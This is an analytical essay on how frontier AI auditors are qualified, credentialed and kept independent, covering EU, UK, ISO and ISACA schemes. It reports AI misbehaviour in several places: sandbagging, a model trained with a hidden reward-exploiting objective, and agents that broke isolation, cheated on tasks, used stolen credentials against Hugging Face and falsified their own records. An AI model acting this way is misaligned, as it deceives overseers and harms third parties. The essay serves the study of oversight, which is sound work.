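General-purpose models come under separate rules, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, and a Code of Practice describes how. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code is voluntary. Following it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the Act.

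In the Code's chapter on safety and security, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what an evaluation team should be able to do. The team should combine technical skill in testing models with knowledge of the particular risk. The Code accepts several signs of expertise:

- research or engineering experience relevant to the risk, which a doctorate or recognised publications can demonstrate
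- having designed a published or widely used evaluation for that risk
- some years of work in a directly relevant field.

These are indications of qualification, not an exam that evaluators must pass. They also apply to the developer's own evaluators, so a company can't meet the standard by assigning a biosecurity test to whichever engineers are available. A biologist who has never tested a language model would need to work with a colleague who has.

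The Code also expects developers to bring in qualified, independent external evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), they need technical knowledge of the subject, whether from research or from working in the field, and must obey strict rules on keeping the developer's information secure and confidential. The developer must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety measures.

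interface, a European think tank, called mandatory assessment by third parties arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting of the Code, and described mounting opposition from industry. The final text requires external evaluation but has two exceptions.

A developer may skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that comparable performance on benchmarks counts towards this. The exception makes sense for a small update, but it should rarely apply to a model that is much more capable than its predecessors. The developer's own specialists make the comparison, and they may be wrong about which differences matter. An outside evaluator would be useful for checking that judgment.

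The other exception applies when the developer has made reasonable efforts, such as a public call, and still can't find a qualified evaluator. It may then go ahead without one, but it should allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Delaying a model because three biosecurity groups were busy seems hard to defend if the model is safe. But a developer could abuse the exception by starting its search late, offering too little money, or setting security conditions that only a large company could meet. Someone outside the developer would have to examine the search, and an auditor with no scientific training could do that by comparing the dates and terms of the call with the developer's release plans.

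The exceptions also show that the Code initially lets developers decide whether they need an evaluator, whether an evaluator is qualified, and what to do about the results. The AI Office can question those decisions later.

### The scientific panel

Article 68 of the AI Act gave the Commission a scientific panel of experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose models. Members must have up-to-date expertise in AI, be independent of AI companies, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) asked candidates for a doctorate or equivalent experience. The call listed fields such as model evaluation, risk assessment, technical safeguards and misuse, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

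A panel member may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with an AI provider during their term, according to the rule quoted in Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Members' declarations of interests are public. The ban on contracts is strict for a field where people often gain experience of frontier models by testing them under contract. It seems to exclude anyone who has such a contract in their own name, but it is less clear whether it excludes someone whose employer has one.

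At least 80% of the panel's members must also come from countries in the EU, the European Free Trade Association or the European Economic Area, with one to three from each country. With 60 seats, that leaves at most 12 for the rest of the world, including the United States and Britain, where many of the people who have worked on frontier models live. These limits are normal for an EU body and may make the panel more trusted in member states, but they were not designed to select the 60 people who know most about dangerous capabilities.

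The European Commission appointed all 60 panel members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes their experience as covering frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact. The members include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the University of Cambridge. No member needs to be an expert in every field, because the panel can assign a question to the members who know the subject.

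### Whether the panel's findings bind the Commission

The panel's strongest tool is a "qualified alert", which it can send to the AI Office when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class. A simple majority must approve the alert, which must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the company to take measures. It may also decide not to use these powers, and it can open an evaluation without an alert, so Stan slightly overstates the alert's effect in writing that it "switches on" the Commission's investigative powers.

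The panel can't compel a company to give it information either. If a third of its members agree, it can ask the Commission to request documents from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. An alert is therefore roughly equivalent to a dissent delivered to a regulator. It has more force than METR's disagreement with Anthropic's reasoning did, because the regulator can act on it against the company's wishes.

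Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. They can come from the panel or elsewhere, but must meet the same criteria as panel members. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, so these experts don't depend on a contract with the developer, whereas METR did. They report their findings to the Commission, which decides what action to take.

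The Omnibus added a similar power over AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, including many that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The Office may appoint "independent external experts and auditors" to help it monitor compliance. The new provision mentions "specific expertise or knowledge" but sets no criteria like those in Article 68. Some of these systems belong to very large online platforms, which must already undergo separate yearly audits under the Digital Services Act.

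### Qualifying an organisation or a person

Authorities approve a notified body as an organisation before it does any work, and the approval covers every assessment within its codes. Under the Code and Article 92, qualification instead depends on whether particular people can evaluate a particular model for a given risk.

In the invented uplift study, the second approach would work better. The developer could hire a biosecurity group to examine the 1.3-fold result, and if the Commission distrusted the group's answer, it could appoint its own biologist and statistician under Article 92. In both reviews, someone who understands pathogens would assess the biologists' argument, whereas an approved organisation might employ excellent biologists but send somebody else.

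But qualifying people for one task has weaknesses. Under the Code, no authority approves evaluators beforehand, so the company under review is the first to judge their competence. A doctorate also doesn't show whether a person's laptop is secure, whether they keep proper records, or who pays for their mistakes. Organisations can be held to rules on all of these, and notified bodies must have confidentiality procedures and, in most cases, liability insurance.

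For frontier models, it would make sense to approve organisations for their security, record-keeping and independence, and to check their auditors' expertise separately for each hazard. SB 813 only provides for designating organisations, so California's agency would have to add the expertise check to its criteria.

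## What must an audit team know?

Checking an auditor's expertise hazard by hazard requires a list of what that expertise includes. The laws mostly leave the list to regulators, but researchers and industry bodies have published partial ones. Brundage and colleagues, who ask for the most, want every frontier AI auditor to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with further specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. They expect auditors to subcontract often, because few organisations will soon have all of these skills.

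### Knowledge of the hazard

An auditor must understand a hazard to tell whether a test measures it. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a company that tests a model's knowledge of pathogens to find out whether the model could help someone make a weapon. A high score might only show that the model knows microbiology. A better test concentrates on the steps that stop most people from succeeding, and a biologist is needed to identify those steps.

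Many cyber tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Someone who has attacked real systems can judge whether an exercise resembles an attack or a puzzle. Loss of control, where a model escapes its developer's oversight, is harder to staff for because nobody has experienced such a catastrophe. The closest substitute is experience with how models behave during tests. For example, some may "sandbag", or deliberately do badly to stay below a danger threshold.

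### Test design and statistics

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies from nine countries and the EU, published advice for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests marked by a computer program, often another language model. It advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start, check whether the model being tested could have seen the questions in training, and use enough questions to support the conclusion.

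If a model answers 50 of 100 independent questions correctly, the 95% interval for its true score runs from about 40% to 60%. Halving that width takes four times as many questions, so the same score on 400 questions gives an interval of about 45% to 55%. An auditor should therefore not be very reassured when a model passes a 55% threshold by five points on a 100-question test. The same question can also produce different answers on different days, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, so a single run is weak evidence.

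The network also wants evaluators to compare the automatic marker with human judgment on a representative sample. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 answers are dangerous, and the marker catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 18 dangerous answers and 49 harmless ones, so the company reports that 6.7% of answers are dangerous when only 2% are. An auditor who knows only the marker's 90% catch rate would not suspect the error.

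A statistician could learn most of this advice quickly, but it covers a small part of the job. The network's advice leaves out uplift studies, expert assessment of specialised tasks, tests of AI agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, and the interpretation of results. Several of those matter more for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

### Drawing out a model's full capability

A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities can mean that the model lacks them or that the tester used it badly. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for instance by rewriting prompts, reducing refusals or giving it better tools. A company that does this poorly will unintentionally underestimate the danger. An auditor therefore needs to know how hard the company tried to elicit the model's capabilities, and what a skilled attacker would have tried next.

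Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompts until the score rises may end up with prompts that suit only the test questions. The International Network recommends recording each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. An auditor without much technical knowledge can check this record.

Elicitation and hazard knowledge are most useful in the same person, because a chemist knows, for example, that a compound has alternative notations that a safety filter might not recognise. The Forum calls people with both skills scarce. Its report describes five kinds of outside assessment and the skills that each requires:

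| Assessment | What the assessor does | Skills required |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Runs the company's tests again | AI engineering, statistics, the hazard |
| Methodology review | Judges whether the tests measure the danger | Evaluation science and the hazard, both in depth |
| Holistic review | Follows the argument from test results to the safety conclusion | Structured safety arguments, systems thinking, the hazard |
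| Open-ended assessment | Tests the model with methods of the assessor's own | Elicitation, evaluation methods, threat modelling, the hazard |
| Adversarial testing | Tries to defeat the safeguards | Attack techniques, the hazard |

Every row requires knowledge of the hazard, so a generalist auditor working alone would not qualify for any of this work. That seems too strict for holistic review, given what Barrett and colleagues found in DeepMind's argument by using a general assurance method. The Forum's members are also the companies under review, and a demanding list gives them grounds to reject an assessor. The requirement is hard to dispute for the other four kinds of work.

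### Security, organisations and evidence

An auditor needs to know information security, both to protect what the company shares and to assess the company's own defences. A company can defend its public product well but keep the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on a poorly defended server. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved. Penetration testers, who break into systems at the owner's request, already know how to look for such weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues advise that the lead auditor see the testers' findings even if the company hires the testers separately.

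To understand an organisation, auditors need to find out who is responsible for what, who wrote the documents and what incentives they had. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest to see. A company may run dozens of versions of its models, including internal ones with broader permissions than the public product, so an accurate audit of the public version can still miss most of the risk. Changing a filter or adding a software tool can also make last month's finding wrong. Staff interviews help because people sometimes describe shortcuts that no document records, though the interviewer may need to be able to recognise an evasive answer.

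Accountants and other generalist auditors know most about evidence. They distinguish what the company told them from what they saw, and they write down their procedure so that someone else could repeat it. If a company refuses access without good reason, financial auditing standards allow them to draw an unfavourable conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do all of this, and also to fix their questions and criteria for success before they see any results.

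AEF-1, a standard recommended by the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the terms on which evaluators work. According to Brundage and colleagues, it calls for evaluators to disclose who they are, what they examined, and any limits on their access or on what they may publish. It also calls for them to be free to choose their methods, including their measures and what counts as passing. The standard works best for evaluators who can design tests themselves, because those who can only rerun the company's tests have no use for that freedom.

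### Four levels of assurance

How much of this an audit needs depends on how sure its readers want to be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and call their cost estimates very uncertain. In the table, "grey-box" access means a partial view of a model's inner workings, and "white-box" access means a full view.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Auditors | What they could still miss |
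|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Prompting several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | One evaluation organisation or a small team | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, test logs, full safety arguments, some training data, staff interviews | Accredited organisations, with subcontractors for some hazards | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
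| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine anything | Several accredited auditors, under an oversight body | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

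At AAL-1, a good evaluation group can do the whole audit. It runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities, interviews a few people and largely relies on what the company tells it for the rest. An AAL-2 audit also needs people who can reproduce the company's own tests, look inside a model for signs of sandbagging and check that the model under audit is the one the public uses. It needs interviewers too, who can find out whether staff follow the written policy when they make decisions.

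At AAL-3, the audit team needs researchers who specialise in interpreting models' internal workings, and specialists who account for a company's computing power to rule out secret training runs. At AAL-4, the team also includes cryptographers and engineers who take computer chips apart to look for tampering. This level is meant for arms control, such as a future agreement between the United States and China.

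Higher AALs mostly add the ability to catch a company that is careless or lying. An AAL-1 audit may already test for biological dangers, and AAL-4 doesn't require a better biologist. A regulator who demanded AAL-3 in the hope of better judgments about pathogens would also need to specify who would make those judgments.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027, if investment began soon.

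### Four teams and a hidden objective

Expertise and access usually increase together as the levels rise, so it is hard to tell which of them makes audits more effective. A 2025 experiment offers a little evidence. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective it would not disclose, then asked teams who knew nothing of this to investigate the model.

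The hidden objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers wrote documents about flaws that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model on them. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. It went on to exploit others it had only read about, which suggested a general tendency to do whatever it had learned reward models favour.

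Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with an AI model that had a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not. The successful methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in unusual ways, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret.

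Four teams are too few to show that access matters more than skill. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. That team may also have been weaker, or unlucky.

In a follow-up study, the researchers tried eight techniques on the same model, this time knowing the answer. Some needed no access to the weights. For example, the model revealed more when it wrote the user's side of a conversation instead of its own. A team that knew this technique, and had an interface that allowed it, might have succeeded with much less access. The three winning teams also had training data containing documents that spelled out the flaws. A real auditor might not have such documents, because an objective that a model picked up by accident might not be described in its training data.

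The participants were AI researchers, so the experiment gives no evidence about how accountants or other generalists would have done with the same materials. Generalists might be able to search a large dataset for something odd, but they probably couldn't interpret a sparse autoencoder. Separating the effects of expertise and access would require many more teams, some expert and some not, with half of each kind given full access. The result suggests that skilled people can fail with roughly AAL-1 access; the winning teams had access closer to AAL-3.

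### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows what an expert team needed to examine a real incident. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. Many had been trying to cheat on tasks that were mistakenly made impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

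Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, who joined them under contract, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

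Three people had six days to review the transcripts. To read them all, each person would have had to read more than 70 a day, and many ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free use, roughly $300 per transcript, and switched off the safety filters that had at first blocked the analysis. METR took no payment. The computing alone cost about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect for an entire AAL-1 audit.

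GPT-5.6 Sol was a poor investigator. One of its analyses left much of the data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. Stan reports that Greenblatt called the work a "slop-vestigation". But the investigators could not realistically have done the work in the time available without the model, and AI tools are likely to become a normal part of auditing at this scale.

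The evidence was unreliable as well. Agents had looked for ways to falsify their records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained a faked entry. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes but could not rule out more convincing ones. A financial auditor would know to ask whether a client had altered the books, but this audit required understanding how an agent could make one command look like another.

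Some of the other work was ordinary auditing. To check whether OpenAI had given them everything, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to an agent in their transcripts. They concluded that those agents were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. A sample of 100 is large enough for this check, because if every message in it can be traced, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all messages are untraceable. A generalist could have designed the check but would have had more difficulty finding the right action in a transcript.

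With more time and data, the investigators corrected errors that their expertise had not prevented. They had about 285 transcripts for their first two visits and received most of the rest for the third. Until then, they thought "PHASEONE", a word used throughout the message board, referred to a stage of the agents' project, but it was an agent's name.

Wijk and colleagues lacked some of the access METR considers necessary. An investigator should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so nobody could rerun it, and the agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour. They could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but couldn't test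 whether the model would do it again.

### Sharing the skills among a team

No one person is likely to have all these skills, so it is sensible to require them of the team, as California's AB 1405 does.

But a team can have every skill on the list and still miss an error that takes two of those skills together to recognize. Suppose the model in the invented uplift study refused a third of the volunteers' questions because of safeguards that a determined attacker could remove. A biologist with no experience of language models might take the 1.3-fold result as the model's limit. An AI engineer would see that the refusals had lowered the result but might not know that the refused questions concerned the hardest step, so each could honestly approve their own part of the study.

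To catch the error, one of them has to know enough about the other's subject to ask about it. This is why it makes sense for the Forum to demand that methodology reviewers know both evaluation science and the hazard in depth. If no one available knows both, the team could at least have its specialists go through the same results together, question by question, instead of submitting separate chapters.

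*Audit Cards*, a 2025 proposal for what audit reports should contain, includes the auditors' expertise and background as part of the context a reader needs. Stating who judged which claim would help even more, since having a distinguished biologist on the team gives readers little assurance if an engineer assessed the biology.

### When the specialist and the lead auditor disagree

Brundage and colleagues hold the lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, so the lead auditor presumably decides when a specialist on the team disagrees. Their proposed dispute procedures, which can end in arbitration, are for disagreements between the auditor and the company.

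The lead auditor will often know less about the hazard than the specialist does, and rules on conflicts of interest may widen the gap. Many of the people who know frontier models best have recently worked for the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that those who would otherwise be excluded by a long waiting period could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but not lead the audit. This protects the audit's independence, but it gives the final decision to someone who may not be able to follow the specialist's argument.

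Some of these disagreements are only apparent. In the invented uplift study, the model could be safe even though the study didn't prove it, so the report can include both statements. It is harder when a biologist on the team thinks the model is dangerous but the lead auditor finds the company's biologists more convincing. If the lead auditor leaves the objection out, readers will see that the team included a biologist and assume the biologist agreed with the favourable report.

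The lead auditor needs the authority to decide, because somebody must sign the report and answer for it. But a specialist who disagrees on a point within their field should be able to have the objection printed under their name, next to the lead auditor's reasons for rejecting it. Brundage and colleagues already want audit records to document the company's objections and how the auditor dealt with them. Objections from the team's own experts should be documented at least as fully.

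## How can an auditor prove competence and stay independent?

People who rely on an audit report usually can't check for themselves whether the team had the skills the audit required, so they need some outward sign of competence. An auditor can join a public register, an individual can pass an exam and receive a certificate, and an organisation can obtain accreditation. A state can also require auditors to hold a licence.

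| Credential | What it tests | Who can withdraw it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Often only whether the auditor has supplied the required information | The body that keeps the register | California's AB 1405 |
| Personal certification | Whether one person has passed an exam or has enough experience | The body that issued the certificate | An AI audit certificate for accountants and IT auditors |
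| Accreditation | Whether an organisation has the staff, procedures and impartiality for the work | The accreditation body | Recognition of firms that certify how companies manage AI |
| State licence | Whatever the state demands before it allows the work | The state | California's November 2026 proposals |

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses "professional registration" to mean that an industry authority has assessed a person's skills and experience against professional standards. This is much closer to holding a licence than to being listed on California's register, which records what auditors write about themselves.

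The difference between a certificate and a licence matters most when an auditor turns out to be bad at the job. An auditor who loses a certificate can keep working for any customer who doesn't require one, but an auditor who loses a licence has to stop.

### ISO/IEC 42006 and the firms that certify AI management

The most detailed requirements in force are in ISO/IEC 42006, a standard published in July 2025 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025). It covers firms that certify AI management systems, which are the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work. Those firms check their clients against another standard, ISO 42001, and accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to check the firms. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), firms must now comply with ISO/IEC 42006 to do accredited work of this kind.

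Each auditor needs:

- an education equivalent to university level
- at least four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems, within the last five years and under a more experienced auditor
- continuing professional development.

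The team leader must also have taken part in every stage of at least three such audits. Until the end of 2027, information security audits can replace some of the AI experience a leader needs.

Someone could meet all of these requirements without having tested a frontier model. They could have spent the year of AI work on a shop's recommendation system. The team as a whole must know about risk assessment, data quality, bias and information security, and about the client's technical field, such as image recognition or fraud detection. The competence requirements don't mention uplift studies, the elicitation of hidden capabilities or any particular hazard. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 is therefore good evidence that a firm can audit how a company manages AI, but almost no evidence that it can judge whether a model is dangerous. A company could follow an orderly process, deserve its certificate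 and still reach the wrong conclusion about its model's pathogen risks. The certificate must state that it doesn't authorise the company to label its products.

Some of the standard's rules would still suit frontier auditors. A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, security or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". If a client withholds confidential information needed for the audit, the certifier must tell the client that the audit can't go ahead. METR and other evaluators, who negotiate their access one contract at a time, have no comparable rule.

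Certifiers must also have insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. A large accounting firm could probably meet this requirement for a frontier developer client, but a nonprofit with a few dozen researchers might struggle.

ISO also separates the person who reviews an audit file from the person who then decides whether to issue the certificate. The reviewer must have the same technical background as the auditors. The decision-maker can have more general knowledge, provided that the two are different employees.

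### ISACA's AI audit certificate

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers individuals a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit. According to ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*, applicants must already hold either ISACA's own qualification for information systems auditors or one of the accounting and internal audit qualifications it lists. Applicants who rely on an accounting or internal audit qualification must also work in IT audit or advice.

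ISACA's AI audit exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours. ISACA's *Advanced in AI Audit Exam Candidate Guide* (2025) gives 46% of the weight to AI operations, 33% to governance and risk, and 21% to auditing tools and techniques. The operations part covers data management, development, threats and changes to AI systems. According to ISACA's course material, the techniques part covers planning, sampling, evidence and reporting.

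A certificate holder could probably check the statistics and the decision rule in the invented uplift study. But a multiple-choice exam can't test whether someone can draw a hidden capability out of a model, and the syllabus doesn't cover biology. Passing shows that an experienced auditor has learned a fair amount about AI, but not that they can judge a frontier model's dangerous capabilities.

The entry rules also exclude many people who can test models. A researcher who has spent five years testing models for biological hazards can't sit the exam without an audit or accounting qualification, but an accountant in an IT advisory role can, even without ever having tested a model. These rules are reasonable for a certificate that extends an auditor's existing training, but it would be a serious mistake for a regulator to require the certificate for auditing frontier models.

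Keeping the AAIA certificate takes little effort. Holders must complete ten hours of AI training a year and keep their underlying qualification active, according to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*. They renew every three years and never retake the exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*. Candidates have five years after passing to apply for the certificate, and the annual training requirement starts the calendar year after certification. So it seems someone who passed in 2026 could become certified in 2031 without any required AI training in between. Holders can lose the certificate for exam fraud.

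### Britain's plan for a profession

Britain has no equivalent yet. The government estimates in its roadmap that about 12,500 people in Britain work in AI assurance, which means measuring and communicating whether AI systems can be trusted. It found the quality of existing certificates hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The government and the Alan Turing Institute also studied what AI auditors need to know. Firms mostly train their own auditors, and newcomers have no clear route into the job.

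The UK government considered certifying individuals, certifying the processes that assurance firms use, and accrediting the firms themselves. It chose to start with individuals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two options. Certifying a process can be slow and costly. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for cybersecurity products, takes six months to a year on average. Certifying a process also fixes it while best practice is still changing, and may give the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist. Accreditation needs technical standards to check firms against, and few were available. UKAS has nevertheless been piloting accreditation for firms that certify companies against ISO 42001.

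In June 2026 the government launched a consortium, chaired by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, to prepare for the creation of a profession. In its first year it is to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information that auditors need from clients. techUK, an industry association that belongs to the consortium, wrote in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that AI auditing would probably be the first specialism to get a certificate, and that the field had no agreed competency framework or professional body. A year after the roadmap, the consortium was still working on the code and the framework, according to techUK's *One year on*.

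A British certificate could show that an auditor is competent to assess dangerous capabilities, depending on how finely the consortium divides the profession. The roadmap discusses the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a common professional standard and recognises separate specialisms under it. A specialism in testing frontier models for biological or cyber hazards could be very useful. A single certificate for everyone who audits AI would have to suit people who check hiring software for bias, so it would be hard to make it require much knowledge of pathogens.

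### Are formal credentials worth having?

Credentials can keep the worst auditors out of the market. The UK roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. That figure is about tools, but customers who can't spot a harmful metric probably can't spot an incompetent auditor either. Credentials also make auditors easier to compare, and they can be revoked if an auditor skips necessary work.

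NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, collected views on this while ISO was still drafting its standard. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wanted licensed auditors whose work peers would review and inspect. ForHumanity, a nonprofit that provides AI audit services, wanted certified auditors to be liable for "false assurance of compliance". Both organisations had an interest in such rules, which would favour people who already work as professional auditors. Still, auditors who could lose their livelihood or be held liable have a strong reason to turn down work they can't do.

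Critics reply that any curriculum will soon be out of date. An exam written before AI agents could attack websites would have had few questions about how agents falsify their records, which mattered a great deal when METR investigated OpenAI's agents. But knowledge of statistics, evidence and how to manage conflicts of interest goes out of date much more slowly, so an exam could test those subjects, and auditors could show their knowledge of current models through recent work. The EU's Code of Practice already accepts a published evaluation as a sign of expertise.

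NTIA also warned that strict credentials could narrow participation and artificially limit the supply of evaluators. ISACA's entry rules illustrate this risk. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with tiered certificates and endorsements for specialities, so a biologist could qualify for biosecurity work without first becoming an accountant. NTIA thought openness about methods might be the most important check on quality, with or without credentials. Openness is cheaper than an exam and excludes nobody. But it works only if enough knowledgeable people read the reports, and companies will want to keep some details confidential.

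Auditors can also keep their credentials after losing the skills that earned them. Ten hours of training a year won't keep anyone abreast of frontier models, and a firm can stay accredited for some time after its best people leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, and it can bar firms from that work. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could revoke accreditation. The government would approve its standards, which would give it legitimacy, but the nonprofit could change its methods about as fast as the industry changes.

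An overseer like this could examine finished audits, which reveal much more about an auditor than an exam result does. But it would also have to establish the competence of its own staff, who would need to tell a good biosecurity review from a bad one. Inspectors could check procedure and documentation easily enough, but they might be less expert at judging the hazard than the people they inspected.

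The overseer could test auditors on models with known problems, as in the 2025 experiment in which four teams searched for a hidden objective. It could train a model to conceal a capability and see which auditors found it, without having to settle an argument between experts. Good evidence would require many such models, though. If an auditor found the problem in ten models out of ten, the overseer could be 95% confident only that the auditor would miss fewer than about 26% of similar problems. With 30 out of 30, the figure would fall to about 10%. The overseer would also have to keep making new models, because auditors would learn what to look for in the old ones.

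### The people who know most are rarely independent

The best way to learn how a frontier model behaves is to work for a company that builds one. Anthropic told NTIA that talent is concentrated inside private AI labs, which reduces the capacity for independent evaluation. People who leave the labs may keep shares in them and often have friends whose work they would review.

Evaluators who have never worked for a lab still depend on labs for access. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, CalMatters reports. Evaluators have told Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that they watch what they say so that companies will invite them back, according to Jefferson Public Radio. This pressure exists even without payment. METR took no money from OpenAI for its investigation, but any evaluator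 that publishes harsh criticism has to wonder whether it will be invited back.

The pressure to please clients is worse because there are so few frontier developers. An accounting firm with a thousand clients can afford to lose one. An evaluator that works equally for five developers risks a fifth of its work by quarrelling with one, and the other four will be watching how it behaves.

Other fields limit such conflicts with waiting periods and bans on owning shares. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, an auditor's independence depends partly on what other services it sold to the online platform in the 12 months before the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between labs and auditors. A wait before joining an auditor keeps former lab staff from reviewing their own recent work, and a wait before joining a lab removes an auditor's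 temptation to go easy on a future employer.

Each independence rule shrinks the pool of competent auditors. Suppose 60 people in the world could competently review a frontier model's biological risks. If half of them had worked for a developer in the last two years, and a third of the rest held shares in one or had a contract with one, only 20 would be left. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have counted the real ones. The 20 would also know less than the 60 about what happens inside a lab. A two-year wait is a bigger problem in AI than in accounting, because by then the person's inside knowledge may concern models that nobody uses any more.

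A narrower rule would bar people only from reviewing their own former employer. A biologist who had left Anthropic could then review OpenAI. This would keep far more people available, although some may be too hard on their former employer's rival or too lenient towards an industry they hope to return to. The narrower rule seems a good compromise for subcontracted specialists, but the lead auditor should probably meet the stricter standard.

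Several people who responded to NTIA pointed out that an auditor can satisfy every written rule on independence and still be captured by whoever pays it. An auditor might also have no ties to the industry mainly because nobody in the industry wanted to hire it.

### Disclosure, payment and assignment

Disclosure is the mildest remedy and excludes nobody. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked for something similar in a letter in September 2026. They also wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, and companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff, as Jefferson Public Radio reports. Admitting several groups may do more good than disclosure, because readers of a disclosure learn that an auditor has a conflict but can't tell how much it changed the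 report. With several groups, if one finds a problem and the others don't mention it, they will have to explain why. A company that drops its harshest critic will also find it harder to hide the reason.

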